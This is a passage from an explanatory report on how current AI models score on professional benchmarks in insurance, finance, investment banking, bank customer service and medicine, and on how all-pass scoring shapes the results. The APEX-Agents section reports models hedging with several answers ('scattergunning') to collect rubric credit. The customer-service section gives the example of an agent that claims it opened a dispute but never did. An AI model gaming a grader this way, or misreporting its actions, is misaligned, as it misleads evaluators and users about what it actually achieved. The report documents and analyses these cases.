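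The second benchmark comes from the Central University of Finance and Economics in Beijing. *Design, Results and Industry Implications of the World's First Insurance Large Language Model…* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models from 2025 or earlier on 14,430 questions. Overall scores ranged from 71 to 90, but models without special insurance training averaged only 60.1 on liability analysis, which means working out what a policy covers. A typical error was to confuse critical illness insurance, which usually pays a fixed sum when a doctor diagnoses a listed disease, with medical insurance, which pays for treatment. A customer who gets the wrong answer may expect money that isn't due.

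The general models did even worse at predicting disease risk from a health check report, a skill that matters when an insurer decides whether to cover someone with high blood pressure. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 55 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 49. Both scored about 85 overall, so an insurer that chose a model by its overall score would not see this weakness.

Actuarial work, the mathematics of premiums and reserves, produced the widest spread of scores. Most models scored below 40, but Gemini 2.5 Pro got 86. The version of Qwen3-32B that reasons before answering scored 54, and the version that doesn't scored 37. Much of the weakness seems to come from particular models rather than the task, so this result is the most likely to be out of date.

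### Insurance claims

The most favourable early evidence comes from *AI-Based Claims Handling* (Winder, Hommel and Hildebrand, 2025), which reports three studies from the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland. The first compared models with human insurance clerks on standard exam cases. The second used simulated claims from four areas of insurance, partly to look for bias. The third compared the models' assessments of real claims with those of an outside firm of claims experts.

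The models were almost perfect on simple claims and reached up to 94% accuracy on complex ones with several parties and policies. They often did better than the humans, and they reduced claims leakage, the money an insurer loses by paying more than it owes. The 94% is the best result, so a typical one may be lower. Even so, a gap of about six points between simple and complex claims is far from a sharp drop, and these models date from May 2025 or earlier.

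EvolutionIQ, a company that sells AI software for managing claims, describes a much worse experience. In a pilot with 50 claims, a language model agreed with the company's existing prediction model 85% to 90% of the time. When the company scaled it up, accuracy fell to between 60% and 70%. EvolutionIQ has a commercial reason to find that general models aren't enough, and disagreement with an older model isn't always an error. But the fall is a reason to be wary of small pilots. If the true rate of agreement were 65%, a representative sample of 50 claims would almost never show 85% or more, so the first 50 claims were probably easier than the rest.

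Claims for injury or disability can involve hundreds of pages of medical notes, and no public benchmark seems to test current models on reading such files for an insurer. The health check results above are the closest evidence, but health check reports are short and the models tested are old. An insurer that wants to use AI for this work will have to test models on its own files.

### Financial questions and company filings

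People with a professional finance qualification or at least six years' experience wrote the finance half of PRBench, the chat benchmark with weighted rubrics. The best finance score Akyürek and colleagues report on the Hard subset is 39%, two points above the best legal score. Both scores come from 2025 models and deliberately hard questions, so we can't infer much about current models from them. Common failures were wrong judgements, incomplete reasoning and answers that didn't show how the model had reached them. For example, a reply might tell a client to refinance a loan but leave out the calculation.

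Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* (2026) tests agents on the kind of research that an investment bank expects from a second- or third-year analyst. The agent can search company filings and the web, look up share prices and use a calculator. Each question has several checks, and some of them are "dealbreakers", facts or figures without which the answer is useless. An answer that misses a dealbreaker scores zero, while one with other mistakes loses only part of the credit. Three LLM judges mark the answers.

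On 9 June 2026, Gemini 3.5 Flash led with 57.9%, followed by Claude Fable 5 with 56.3%. No model answered more than about 46% of the questions perfectly. The best scores varied enormously by type of question:

| Type of question | Example | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings analysis and general questions about filings | Compare how efficiently Home Depot and Lowe's manage their stock | Over 70% |
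| Disclosure and market analysis | Track how Boeing changed its segment reporting over three years | Mid-60s |
| Adjustments and comparisons between companies | Rank large US banks by capital above the legal minimum | 45–50% |
| Past deals and financial modelling | Judge whether Ralph Lauren could justify buying Capri, another fashion group | 23% or less |

This is one of the largest drops in any professional benchmark. The dealbreaker rule probably makes it larger, because a financial model has many intermediate figures and an error in any one can reduce the score to zero. On one modelling question, the small model GPT-5.4 Nano produced nearly correct numbers but still failed most of the checks. The results are six months old and predate GPT-6 and Gemini 4, so newer models probably score higher.

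The right answer can be hard to determine, as one published error shows. A model was asked whether Centene, a US health insurer, had to pay its policyholders a rebate in 2020 or 2025. US insurers owe a rebate when they spend too small a share of premiums on care. The model calculated that Centene had spent 86.2% in 2020 and 91.9% in 2025, both above the usual minimum of 80% or 85%. It answered "yes" for some of Centene's local plans and "no" for the company as a whole.

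The answer scored 60 because the checks required a plain statement that Centene owed no rebate in either year. The model had a point, though, because US insurers calculate these rebates state by state, and the answer cited $87.5 million that a Centene subsidiary had paid to customers in Missouri in 2025. A health insurance specialist might well agree with it. But the model gave two answers, so a busy reader who wanted one had to choose between them.

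### Investment banking without tools

Mercor, a company that hires professionals to write tests and training data for AI developers, runs two benchmarks that cover investment banking and other professions. In APEX, the simpler one, the model gets a task with a few source documents and replies once. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks, which would take an expert about three and a half hours on average (Fennelly, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025, *The AI Productivity Index (APEX)*). Three LLM judges vote on whether the response meets each criterion in a rubric, and the score is the share of criteria the response meets. On the investment banking tasks, the judges agreed with human experts on 88% of criteria.

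GPT-5 led the first version of Mercor's APEX benchmark in August 2025, with 64.2% across all professions. Gemini 3.8 Flash led the investment banking part in September 2026 with 73.2%, according to Mercor's *Best AI models for investment banking analysts* (2026). By November, Gemini 4 Argon had the best score across all professions, 81.1%, according to Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*.

One sample task shows how an early error spreads. The model has to calculate the cost of capital for Coupang, an online retailer, from share prices, interest rates and an annual report. The cost of capital is the return that investors expect, and analysts use it to turn future profits into a present value. It depends on beta, which measures how strongly the share price moves with the market:

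Cost of equity = risk-free rate + beta × market premium

Cost of capital = equity share × cost of equity + debt share × after-tax cost of debt

A hypothetical company is financed with 90% equity and 10% debt. Its debt costs 4% after tax, the risk-free rate is 4%, and the market premium is 5%. If its beta is 1.2, its cost of equity is 10% and its cost of capital is 9.4%. A model that wrongly calculates beta as 0.9 gets 8.5% and 8.05% instead. If the company's cash flow grows by 3% a year, its value is next year's cash flow divided by the difference between the cost of capital and 3%, so the wrong beta raises the valuation by about 27%.

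The rubric for this task has ten criteria, spread over ten outputs. If each output has one criterion, a model that gets beta wrong fails three criteria: beta, the cost of equity and the final cost of capital. Its answer would still score 70%, close to the best average in September, even though no banker could use the main result. Models do tend to get beta and the figures that depend on it wrong on this task.

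### Investment banking with a project's files

*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) is closer to a working day at a bank. Teams of professionals acted out projects for five to ten days, producing emails, chats, spreadsheets and slides. An agent gets a short request and access to all of this material, which averages 166 files per project. One task asks for a company's price-earnings ratio, using the share price from a valuation model and the earnings from a particular set of accounts. The main score is the all-pass rate on a single attempt.

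In January 2026 the best models, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, completed 27.3% of the investment banking tasks. By September, according to Mercor's *Best AI models for investment banking analyst agents* (2026), Gemini 3.7 Flash completed 71.3%. Mercor changed the software that runs the agents between the two dates, but this doesn't seem to have made the test easier, because the score of an old model, GPT OSS 120B, fell from 2.7% to 0.9%.

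Part of the increase may have come from hedging, however. In July, Mercor noticed that some models were giving several answers to questions with only one right answer. The rubrics checked only whether the right answer was present, so these models gained points by listing several. Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*, call this "scattergunning". They rewrote the tasks so that each has a single answer that the agent can find in the files, warned the models not to hedge, and trained the judge to give no credit for any criterion on which a model hedged. Some older models' scores then fell by more than 20 points.

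This change makes sense for a banker who needs one number. It would be a bad change in other settings, because a model that has learned always to commit to an answer may do so even when information is missing. Bennett and colleagues accept that hedging can be right when a task leaves something open, so they first made sure that each task had one answer.

On the new version, Claude Fable 5.1 led in September with 68.6% across banking, consulting and law. GPT-6 Astra was the most consistent model, completing 56.3% of the tasks on all four attempts. If its failures had been random, even a model with the leading score of 68.6% on a single attempt would have completed only about 22% of the tasks all four times. So GPT-6 Astra can do most of these tasks reliably but repeatedly fails others. This pattern looks more like a performance cliff than the scattered errors on UNDERWRITE do.

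The most telling error was failing to look for the firm's own conventions. One bank may always use the median of a group of companies where another uses the mean, and APEX-Agents 1.1 often hides such preferences in an email or an old spreadsheet. Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol searched the project's messages in only about 15% of runs, although they were told that useful information might be there. When Kimi K3 did search, its success rate was almost 30 points higher. A wrong convention is hard to spot because the calculation is otherwise correct.

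Agents fail other tasks because their answers are not precise enough. In one example, the agent edits a merger model to show how the deal would change earnings per share for the shareholders of two companies. It has to fill in eight cells for different prices and proportions of cash, and it fails the task if any cell is not correct to two decimal places.

The scores also depend on the setup. In Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*, the best investment banking score is 55.7%, from Claude Fable 5.1, about 12 points below the best scores in law and consulting. This is far below the figures for Gemini 3.7 Flash, possibly because the software differed or because models that hedged were removed. On the November leaderboard, Gemini 4 Carbon scores 84.2% across all three jobs. That is probably a criterion pass rate, which Mercor names as the leaderboard's main measure, so the share of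 fully correct tasks is likely lower.

### Customer service at a bank

Models score lower on customer service than on investment banking, even though customer service sounds easier. In τ³-Banking, a benchmark from the AI company Sierra, an agent handles requests such as disputed payments and account changes. The rules are spread over about 700 policy documents that refer to one another. Marking is based on what happened in the bank's systems, not on how good the conversation sounded. An agent that politely tells a customer it has opened a dispute, but never opens it, fails the task.

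When Mercor ran the test's 97 tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored highest at 59.8%, followed by Gemini 4 Argon at 58.1%. The margins of error are eight or nine points, so the ranking of the top models is unreliable. On a separate accounting benchmark, Gemini 4 Argon scored 71.5%.

Gemini 4 Argon also passed all 48 of Coverage Cat's workflow tasks. In both tests, an agent has to follow written rules and act on a customer's behalf. Coverage Cat's tasks use eight rule templates, while the bank's agent has to find the right passage among hundreds of documents and notice when another document changes its meaning. The size of the rulebook could plausibly explain the 42-point gap, though the tests differ in other ways. An insurer or a bank with decades of accumulated policies should expect results closer to the lower score.

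## How well do models do medical work?

AI systems now diagnose difficult written cases more accurately than generalist doctors working alone, and they do about as well on medical puzzles as on ordinary emergencies. This is stronger evidence against a sharp drop in performance on expert-level work than anything from law, insurance or finance. Results are worse when models have to produce a full treatment plan, and much worse when members of the public use a model to decide what to do about symptoms. But few of the studies that report failures also tested doctors, who might have made the same mistakes.

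### Microsoft's diagnosis test

In October 2026 the journal *Science* published Microsoft's study of a diagnostic system, MAI-DxO. On 304 very hard cases, the system found the right diagnosis 83.2% of the time, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials. On 325 more typical emergency cases, it scored 80.3% and the physicians 46.8%, according to the study's abstract, quoted in *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026).

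The hard cases come from a series in the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) that presents puzzling patients for other doctors to learn from. An exam question would give all the facts at once. Microsoft's benchmark, SDBench, makes the doctor or the AI system collect them. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, an earlier version of the study, describe the procedure:

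1. The doctor or system reads two or three sentences about a patient, such as a young woman with a sore throat and bleeding that drugs haven't cured.
2. It asks questions or orders tests. It must name each test, because a request for "blood work" is too vague.
3. A language model called the gatekeeper looks in the full case file and reveals only the requested facts. If the file has no such test, the gatekeeper makes up a result that fits the case, since "not available" would hint that the test was a dead end.
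4. The doctor or system commits to one diagnosis.
5. An LLM judge compares it with the published diagnosis on a scale from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct, because the patient's treatment would be largely the same.

The gatekeeper and the judge are both language models, and either could distort the result, so Microsoft had physicians check them. The physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies, flagged eight, and found none that gave away the diagnosis. They also graded 112 diagnoses themselves and disagreed with the judge's grades on five, four of which they thought were too strict.

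MAI-DxO makes one language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, one chooses tests, one argues against the favourite diagnosis, one watches the cost, and one checks the work for consistency. In one case from the 2025 version, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model on its own suspected antibiotic poisoning, ordered tests including a brain scan, and got the diagnosis wrong at an estimated cost of $3,431. With the panel, o3 asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and got the diagnosis right for $795.

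The panel explains only part of the high scores. GPT-5 alone got 78.9% of the hard cases right, and MAI-DxO added about four percentage points and cut the estimated cost per case by about $3,000, according to Сизов (2026) in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*. The newer GPT-5.5 gained more from the panel, rising from 72% to almost 87%. The panel made little difference to either model on the emergency cases.

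The models' scores did not collapse on the NEJM cases, which suggests that specialised medicine is not beyond them. MAI-DxO scored three points higher on these cases than on the ordinary emergencies, while the physicians scored 11 points lower. GPT-5.5 without the panel did worse on the hard cases than on the emergencies, but its score fell only 13 points, from about 85% to 72%.

The comparison between the two sets is rough, because they differ in more than difficulty. Nori, Daswani and colleagues explain in *SDBench* that the emergency cases come from hospital records and read more like discharge summaries. A routine record may leave out details that a journal would print, which could make an ordinary case harder to solve on paper than it was in the hospital.

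### What the simulation leaves out

The physicians' scores depend heavily on the test conditions. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that they scored 36% on the hard cases with textbooks and online references but only 22% without. They also worked alone, whereas in a hospital a generalist who suspected a rare cancer would refer the patient to an oncologist. The study did not test specialists or teams. If references alone raise scores by 14 points, help from colleagues would probably raise them a good deal too. The study shows that the system beats a generalist working alone on these cases, which is easier than beating a hospital's staff working together.

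The NEJM cases also include no healthy patients and none with a harmless complaint, so Nori and colleagues could not measure false alarms, which matter a great deal in ordinary practice. Suppose 10 in 1,000 patients at a clinic have a serious disease. A system that recognises 83% of them finds about eight. If it also wrongly diagnoses a serious disease in 5% of the other 990, it raises about 50 false alarms, and only about one alarm in seven is real. The 5% is invented for this example, and a clinic could not work out the true rate from the 83% score.

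The gatekeeper is also easier to question than a real patient, because it can interpret every question, has perfect recall and answers in clinical language. Real patients leave things out, and someone has to examine them before there is a finding to report.

Memorisation is a smaller worry. The test includes NEJM cases from as far back as 2017, and a model may have seen some of them in training. Microsoft therefore set aside the 56 most recent cases, most of them published after the 2025 models' training data ended. Those models did at least as well on these as on the older cases. The check can't rule out memorisation in models trained later, such as GPT-5.5.

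Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a study, also in *Science*, that gave an OpenAI reasoning model the records of real patients from a Boston emergency department. The model's diagnosis was correct or close in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). That gap is about nine of the 76 patients, so the size of the model's advantage is uncertain. The model also relied on notes written by hospital staff, who had already questioned and examined the patients.

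Google let its chatbot take medical histories from 98 real patients. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that supervising physicians never had to stop a chat for safety reasons but corrected or added to as many as six chats. The study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether the chatbot did better or worse than a doctor would have.

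Microsoft plans a larger study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients who agree will get their usual care and also talk to MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its advice with the doctors'. The study should begin to show how far the 83% result holds for real patients.

### Five cases that models got wrong

The most worrying recent result comes from a much smaller test. *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models on Expert-Authored Clinical Reasoning* (Ismail, Chen and Merali, 2026) gave three models five invented cases written by practising clinicians, including a cardiac arrest during brain surgery and a burst artery at a hospital with no vascular surgeon. The models had to produce usable work, such as a treatment plan, in a single reply without tools. Clinicians marked the replies against weighted rubrics with 184 criteria in total.

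Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47%, GPT 5.4 38% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 37%. The results varied sharply by the kind of criterion:

| Kind of criterion | Number of criteria | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT 5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 123 | 28.5% | 30.9% | 42.3% |
| Safety | 67 | 38.8% | 40.3% | 44.8% |
| Instruction following | 8 | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Style | 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

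One case shows reasoning the models missed. A patient at a rural hospital seems to have pneumonia but actually has salicylate poisoning (salicylates are the family of drugs that includes aspirin). The patient has also been taking an anti-inflammatory painkiller, a diuretic and the blood pressure drug losartan. A doctor should notice that these three drugs together can injure the kidneys, and that injured kidneys remove salicylate more slowly, which makes the poisoning more severe and longer-lasting. None of the models connected the drugs to the kidney injury and the kidney injury to the poisoning.

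However, Ismail and colleagues kept a case only if the three models averaged below 60% on it, so low scores were guaranteed. Nobody can work out how often a model would fail on a typical hard case without knowing how many cases this rule removed. The study also has no scores for doctors, and it tested models older than GPT-6 and Gemini 4.

One case lowers the models' results considerably. It concerns a woman with severe asthma who is pregnant with twins and has pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure, and the models scored between 7% and 12% on it. Across all five cases, 55 of the 108 criteria that the clinicians rated as critical were missed by every model, and 33 of those 55 belong to this case. Without it, the share of critical criteria that every model missed falls from 51% to 31%, and the models' average scores rise to between 45% and 56%.

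The main safety question in that case was whether to use labetalol, a blood pressure drug that can narrow the airways. The rubric required the models to call it a relative contraindication, meaning that a doctor should weigh the risk against the benefit. All three models ruled it out. This is less clearly a mistake than the score suggests, because the US label for labetalol lists bronchial asthma as a contraindication. If other criteria assumed that the drug was still an option, the models could have lost many points over one debatable judgement.

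Ismail and colleagues call their main finding an inversion of clinical priority, because the models met 80% to 90% of the trivial criteria but only 32% to 42% of the critical ones. There were only ten trivial criteria, though. The models handled presentation well but got much of the medicine wrong, and they did about as badly on criteria of middling importance as on critical ones, so importance doesn't seem to explain which criteria they met.

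The selection rule can't explain that contrast. It required a low total score, which depends almost entirely on clinical content, so it would not have raised the marks for style. Because this small study selected for low scores, it is weak evidence of how often models fail, but it is better evidence of what their failures look like. A reader would find the requested headings and tables whether or not the plan was safe.

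### HealthBench and the doctors' baseline

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025, with 5,000 realistic health conversations and 48,562 grading criteria written with 262 physicians who, between them, had practised in 60 countries. The best model at the time scored 60% overall and 32% on a "Hard" subset of 1,000 conversations. Three months later, GPT-5 scored 46% on that subset. OpenAI chose the hard conversations because models scored poorly on them, so the gap between the overall and "Hard" scores, like the gap in PRBench, is not evidence of a sharp drop in ability.

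On HealthBench, physicians who wrote their own replies without AI scored well below the best models. A model's score of 60% may therefore sound mediocre, but it is higher than doctors scored when marked the same way. Physicians improved replies written by models from September 2024, but they did not improve those written by the April 2025 models.

The doctors' low scores don't prove that their advice was worse. The doctors tended to write shorter replies, which meet fewer criteria, and few doctors routinely write long chat messages at work. But a rubric score of 40% or 60% can't be read as a grade on a scale where a competent doctor gets 100%, and this also applies to the five difficult cases.

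### Counting harm instead of points

*First, Do NOHARM* (Wu, Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) examined how a model's advice could affect the patient, whereas a rubric rewards an answer for what it includes. The study used 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for advice. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions by how much each would help or harm the patient. A model could do harm by recommending a dangerous action or by leaving out a necessary one.

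Among the 31 models, the worst gave advice that could cause severe harm in 22% of cases. Omissions made up 77% of the errors. Suppose an older man has anaemia from a lack of iron, and a model recommends iron tablets but not a check for bleeding in the bowel. The tablets are appropriate, and every sentence in the reply may be true, but the man could have bowel cancer. A doctor who checks the reply line by line won't find the omission, and doctors sometimes accept AI advice even when the error is visible.

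The same study found that the best models were safer, by about ten percentage points on average, than generalist physicians, who also made dangerous omissions. This comparison is the most useful one for a hospital because it measures harm and includes doctors' results on the same cases. The study also suggests that the choice of model matters a great deal. General ability was only a moderate guide to safety, so a hospital that picked the model with the best exam results would not necessarily get the safest one.

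### Changed questions and late evidence

Models may also do well on exams partly because the questions are familiar. Since 2023, they have scored above 85% on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the correct option in such questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct in 68 of them. A doctor who had worked out the answer would see that it wasn't listed, while a model that had learned which option usually goes with which symptoms would pick a wrong one.

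Every model's accuracy fell, by 9 to 38 percentage points. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which reason at length before they answer, lost the least. A 38-point drop is large for such a small change, but it doesn't prove that the models had been matching patterns. Some may avoid "none of the others", which is rarely the right answer in an exam, and the study didn't test whether doctors avoid it too. These models are also nearly two years old, and the kind of reasoning that reduced the drop has since become standard.

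Models also struggle when new evidence contradicts an early impression. In another of the five cases from Ismail and colleagues, a patient comes into hospital with heart failure, and the obvious worry is excess fluid. A later blood test shows that BNP, a marker of strain on the heart, has fallen from 1,240 to 680, evidence that the fluid problem is improving. All three models kept the original diagnosis and didn't use the result. Ismail and colleagues also cite a 2025 benchmark based on emergency room notes, on which accuracy declined as evidence accumulated.

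The hand sanitiser case suggests a partial remedy. When Nori and colleagues looked at cases where o3 and MAI-DxO disagreed, o3 alone seemed to stick with its first diagnosis, while the MAI-DxO panel more often looked for evidence against its leading diagnosis and revised it. The doctor who argues against the group is there to prompt this. But the panel differs from o3 alone in several ways, so its better results don't prove that this role was responsible.

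Models also seem weaker at the start of a case than at the end. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports that a study led by Arya Rao at Harvard Medical School found models highly accurate on the final diagnosis but worse at the differential diagnosis, the list of diseases that could explain the symptoms so far. That list determines which tests a doctor orders. A benchmark that grades only the final diagnosis would miss this weakness, unless the model has to request the evidence itself, as in SDBench.

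### When the public asks

The largest drop in medical performance has little to do with how difficult the medicine is. In *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain doctor-written descriptions of everyday medical situations. Participants had to decide what might be wrong and what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models, while a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

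Given the full descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 35% of cases and chose the right action in less than 45%, no better than the control group.

The participants had all the facts in front of them, but many typed only some of them because they didn't know which ones mattered. A doctor would have asked about the missing facts, but the models often answered straight away. In roughly a third of conversations, they never mentioned any relevant condition.

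More is lost when people interpret the model's replies. Even when a model mentioned a relevant condition, it was often one of several suggestions, and the person had no good way to choose between them. Overall, the success rate fell from 95% to about two thirds in the conversation, and then to about one third in the person's final answer. The two losses are similar in size, and a more knowledgeable model would not necessarily fix either.

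Small differences in wording could also be dangerous. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a type of bleeding around the brain, in very similar messages. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room and had no reason to suspect the advice was wrong.

The models in this experiment, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, date from 2024, and current models may ask better questions, which would reduce the first loss. But the experiment also casts doubt on how developers test for this problem, because the results were better when the researchers replaced the participants with language models playing patients. SDBench's gatekeeper is a similar simulated informant, so its scores are weak evidence of how well MAI-DxO would do with a frightened person typing on a phone.

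### Why the results differ

The studies disagree less than their headline numbers suggest, because they ask for different things:

| Study | Who gathers the facts | What counts as success | AI result | Doctors' result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, hard cases | The AI system, from a simulated file | One correct diagnosis | 83% | 36% |
| Emergency records | Hospital staff | A correct or close diagnosis | 67% | 55% |
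| NOHARM | The referring doctor | Avoiding harmful advice and omissions | Best models about 10 points safer than doctors | Baseline for the comparison |
| Ismail and colleagues | The author of the case | Meeting weighted criteria | 37–47% | Not tested |
| Bean and colleagues | A member of the public | Naming a relevant condition | Below 35% with a user, 95% alone | Not tested |

Models beat doctors where the facts are available in writing and the task ends in one diagnosis. Broad memory helps most here, since no generalist has read about every rare disease. A treatment plan can go wrong in many more ways, because it must name the disease and also account for other drugs, the hospital's equipment and what the doctor should not do. A model that gets each of ten such points right 90% of the time, independently, would get all ten right only 35% of the time (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35).

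How hard a task is for a human expert poorly predicts where these failures occur. MAI-DxO solves cases that most generalists can't, while a member of the public can get bad advice about a sudden headache from a model that can identify its possible causes. This pattern fits a jagged frontier, where ability varies unevenly across tasks, much better than a single sharp drop at the edge of specialist knowledge.

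It is harder to say whether models are worse than doctors at treatment plans. The five failed cases suggest they might be, but NOHARM suggests the best models are not. Grading doctors on the same five cases with the same rubrics would help settle this. On the emergency room benchmark that Ismail and colleagues cite, physicians scoring the same final diagnosis agreed exactly only 53% of the time, so doctors might well score below 100% too.

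## Is there really a sharp drop, or does the scoring create it?

The scoring creates a good part of the sharp drop. When a task passes only if every criterion is met, small differences in the quality of the work become large differences in the share of tasks that pass. Several of the hardest tests also keep only tasks that models have already failed. Studies that compare easier with harder work mostly find a moderate decline, and one found that performance rose on harder legal work. Strict marking is still appropriate for some kinds of work, where a single omission does as much harm as a page of errors, and a firm that does such work should plan around the low score.

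### The arithmetic of all-pass marking

Suppose a rubric has n criteria and a model meets each with probability p. If success on one criterion tells us nothing about the others, the chance of meeting the first two is p × p, and the chance of meeting all of them is

All-pass rate = p^n

| Share of criteria met | All-pass rate with 10 criteria | All-pass rate with 60 criteria |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.2% |
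| 95% | 60% | 5% |
| 98% | 82% | 30% |
| 99% | 90% | 55% |
| 99.8% | 98% | 89% |

A model that meets 98% of criteria passes 82% of the short tasks and 30% of the long ones. If the short tasks are routine questions and the long ones are specialist assignments, the results show a sharp drop, even though the model is equally likely to meet each criterion in both. Scores can also rise quickly. In the last column, a model that improves from meeting 95% of criteria to 99% goes from passing almost no tasks to passing more than half.

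Harvey's legal benchmark has about 60 criteria per task (75,000 divided by 1,250). In Vals AI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra meets 94.6% of criteria. If it met each criterion independently, it would complete 3.6% of tasks (0.946^60), but it actually completes 16.3%.

Part of the gap could come from rubrics of different lengths. If half the tasks had 30 criteria and half had 90, the average would still be 60, but the prediction would rise to 9.8%, because short rubrics are much easier to satisfy. The private tasks that Vals AI uses may also have fewer criteria than the public ones. If rubric length doesn't explain the whole gap, the errors must cluster, with several in some tasks and none in others. Clustering would be unsurprising because one early mistake can make an agent fail several criteria, as in the change-of-control report.

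However, the clustering seems mild. In 100 tasks with 60 criteria each, a model that misses 5.4% of criteria misses 324 in total. If it misses none in 16 tasks, it misses an average of almost four in each of the other 84. The typical failed memo is therefore good but needs several corrections.

A model's criterion score also nearly determines its task score. Vals AI reports both scores for eight models, and the formula gives each model's observed task score with a value of n between 30 and 37, as if a task had about 34 independent requirements. Gemini 4 Argon leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points in tasks completed but by less than two points in criteria met, so someone who saw only the task scores would probably overestimate the difference between the two models.

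To complete 90% of tasks with 60 criteria each, a model could miss only about one criterion in 570 if misses were independent. GPT-6.2 Astra misses one in 19. Misses have so far tended to cluster in the same tasks, and if that continued, a miss rate of about one in 320 would be enough, which is still far lower than Astra's.

On a strict test, the judge would have to be nearly as accurate as the model. Suppose a memo must meet all of about 60 criteria to pass. If an LLM judge wrongly and independently fails 1% of the criteria that a memo meets, a flawless memo passes only 55% of the time. On Mercor's investment banking tasks, the LLM judges and human experts disagreed on 12% of criteria. Not every disagreement is a wrongly failed criterion, but judge errors may cause some of the shortfall on strict tests.

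### When one omission ruins the work

If a lawyer writing a memo overlooks a contract's deadline for giving notice, the client may lose a right under the contract, even if the memo's other 59 points are accurate. Artificial Analysis defends the all-pass rate on similar grounds, saying it reflects the high standard of professional legal work.

*GDP.pdf* (Garre, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) gives examples in which partial credit would mislead. The benchmark, built at the data company Surge AI, has 100 questions about real professional documents such as leases, insurance policies and floor plans. One question asks whether two parts of an auto policy apply to a highway collision with a motorhome used as a full-time home. Models worked out who was at fault and correctly read the clause that grants cover, but stopped before the exclusions. The policy didn't pay because those exclusions remove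 a vehicle used as a residence from the definition of an "uninsured motor vehicle".

Another question asks for the first five companies to offer paid bereavement leave, in order. A footnote changes Mastercard's date and takes it out of the top five. A list that includes Mastercard can still have four of the five names right, and it would score well on a test that measures overlap with the reference answer. But the person who asked would be using a wrong list with no reason to suspect it.

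The objection to all-pass marking is that it treats every failure as equally bad. One medical task published with Artificial Analysis' *GDP.pdf Benchmark*, an independent run of the same test, was to identify which types of Ehlers-Danlos syndrome, a connective tissue disorder, are linked to mutations in a certain gene. Gemini 3.5 Flash named the right type and described its symptoms and inheritance correctly. It met 10 of the 11 criteria but failed the task because it listed a related syndrome as a separate type. This error could matter to a geneticist writing up a diagnosis but might make no difference to a family doctor only deciding whether to refer the patient.

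The best evidence on how bad failures are comes from Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, in *GDPval*. They collected 1,320 tasks from professionals in 44 occupations, who had 14 years of experience on average. For 220 of these tasks, experts compared a model's work with a professional's without being told which was which. The researchers then took the tasks that GPT-5 had lost and asked other experts to rate its work:

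- About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". Roughly 3% were catastrophic, meaning that the work would be harmful or dangerously wrong if someone used it.
- In 23%, the second expert disagreed with the first and preferred the model's work.
- The remaining half or so were "acceptable but subpar", usable work that a human had done better.

An all-pass score could give the same failing mark to a report that lacks some detail and a report that recommends fraud. A firm needs to know how many of each it would get.

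The value of a near miss also depends on what the professional does with it. In GDPval, a task took a professional 404 minutes on average, and reviewing a model's attempt took 109. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated the time saved if the professional tries the model once and redoes the whole task by hand when the result isn't good enough. GPT-5, which won 39% of the time, sped up the work by a factor of only 1.12.

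Now suppose an hour of editing could fix each failed attempt. The average time per task would fall from about 360 minutes to 150, and the work would go 2.7 times faster. The one-hour figure is hypothetical, and the calculation assumes the reviewer finds every error. But it shows that the same model can save almost no time or a great deal, depending on whether its failures can be fixed.

All-pass marking suits work that goes out without a thorough check, or in which one error can undo the rest, such as a list of the consents needed before a deal closes, a decision on an insurance claim, a prescription or a court filing. The criterion pass rate is better for first drafts and research notes that an expert will rework. A blind comparison with existing work is the most useful test for a firm deciding whether to change how it does a job, because people make mistakes too.

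For many jobs, the best scoring method would require a pass on every critical criterion and give partial credit for the rest. Vals AI's finance test does this with its dealbreakers. An answer with a harmless fault, such as the wrong format in Coverage Cat's insurance test, would then lose a few points instead of failing the whole task. But somebody has to decide in advance which criteria are critical, and experts may disagree.

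### Four tests, four ways of marking

The same answers can look mediocre or poor depending on how they are scored. *$OneMillion-Bench* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has 400 tasks in law, finance, health care, industry and natural science, half in English and half in Chinese. Experts weighted the criteria from −20 to +10. As in PRBench, there are penalties for faults such as invented facts or unsafe advice. The benchmark also counts a task as passed if the answer scores at least 70%.

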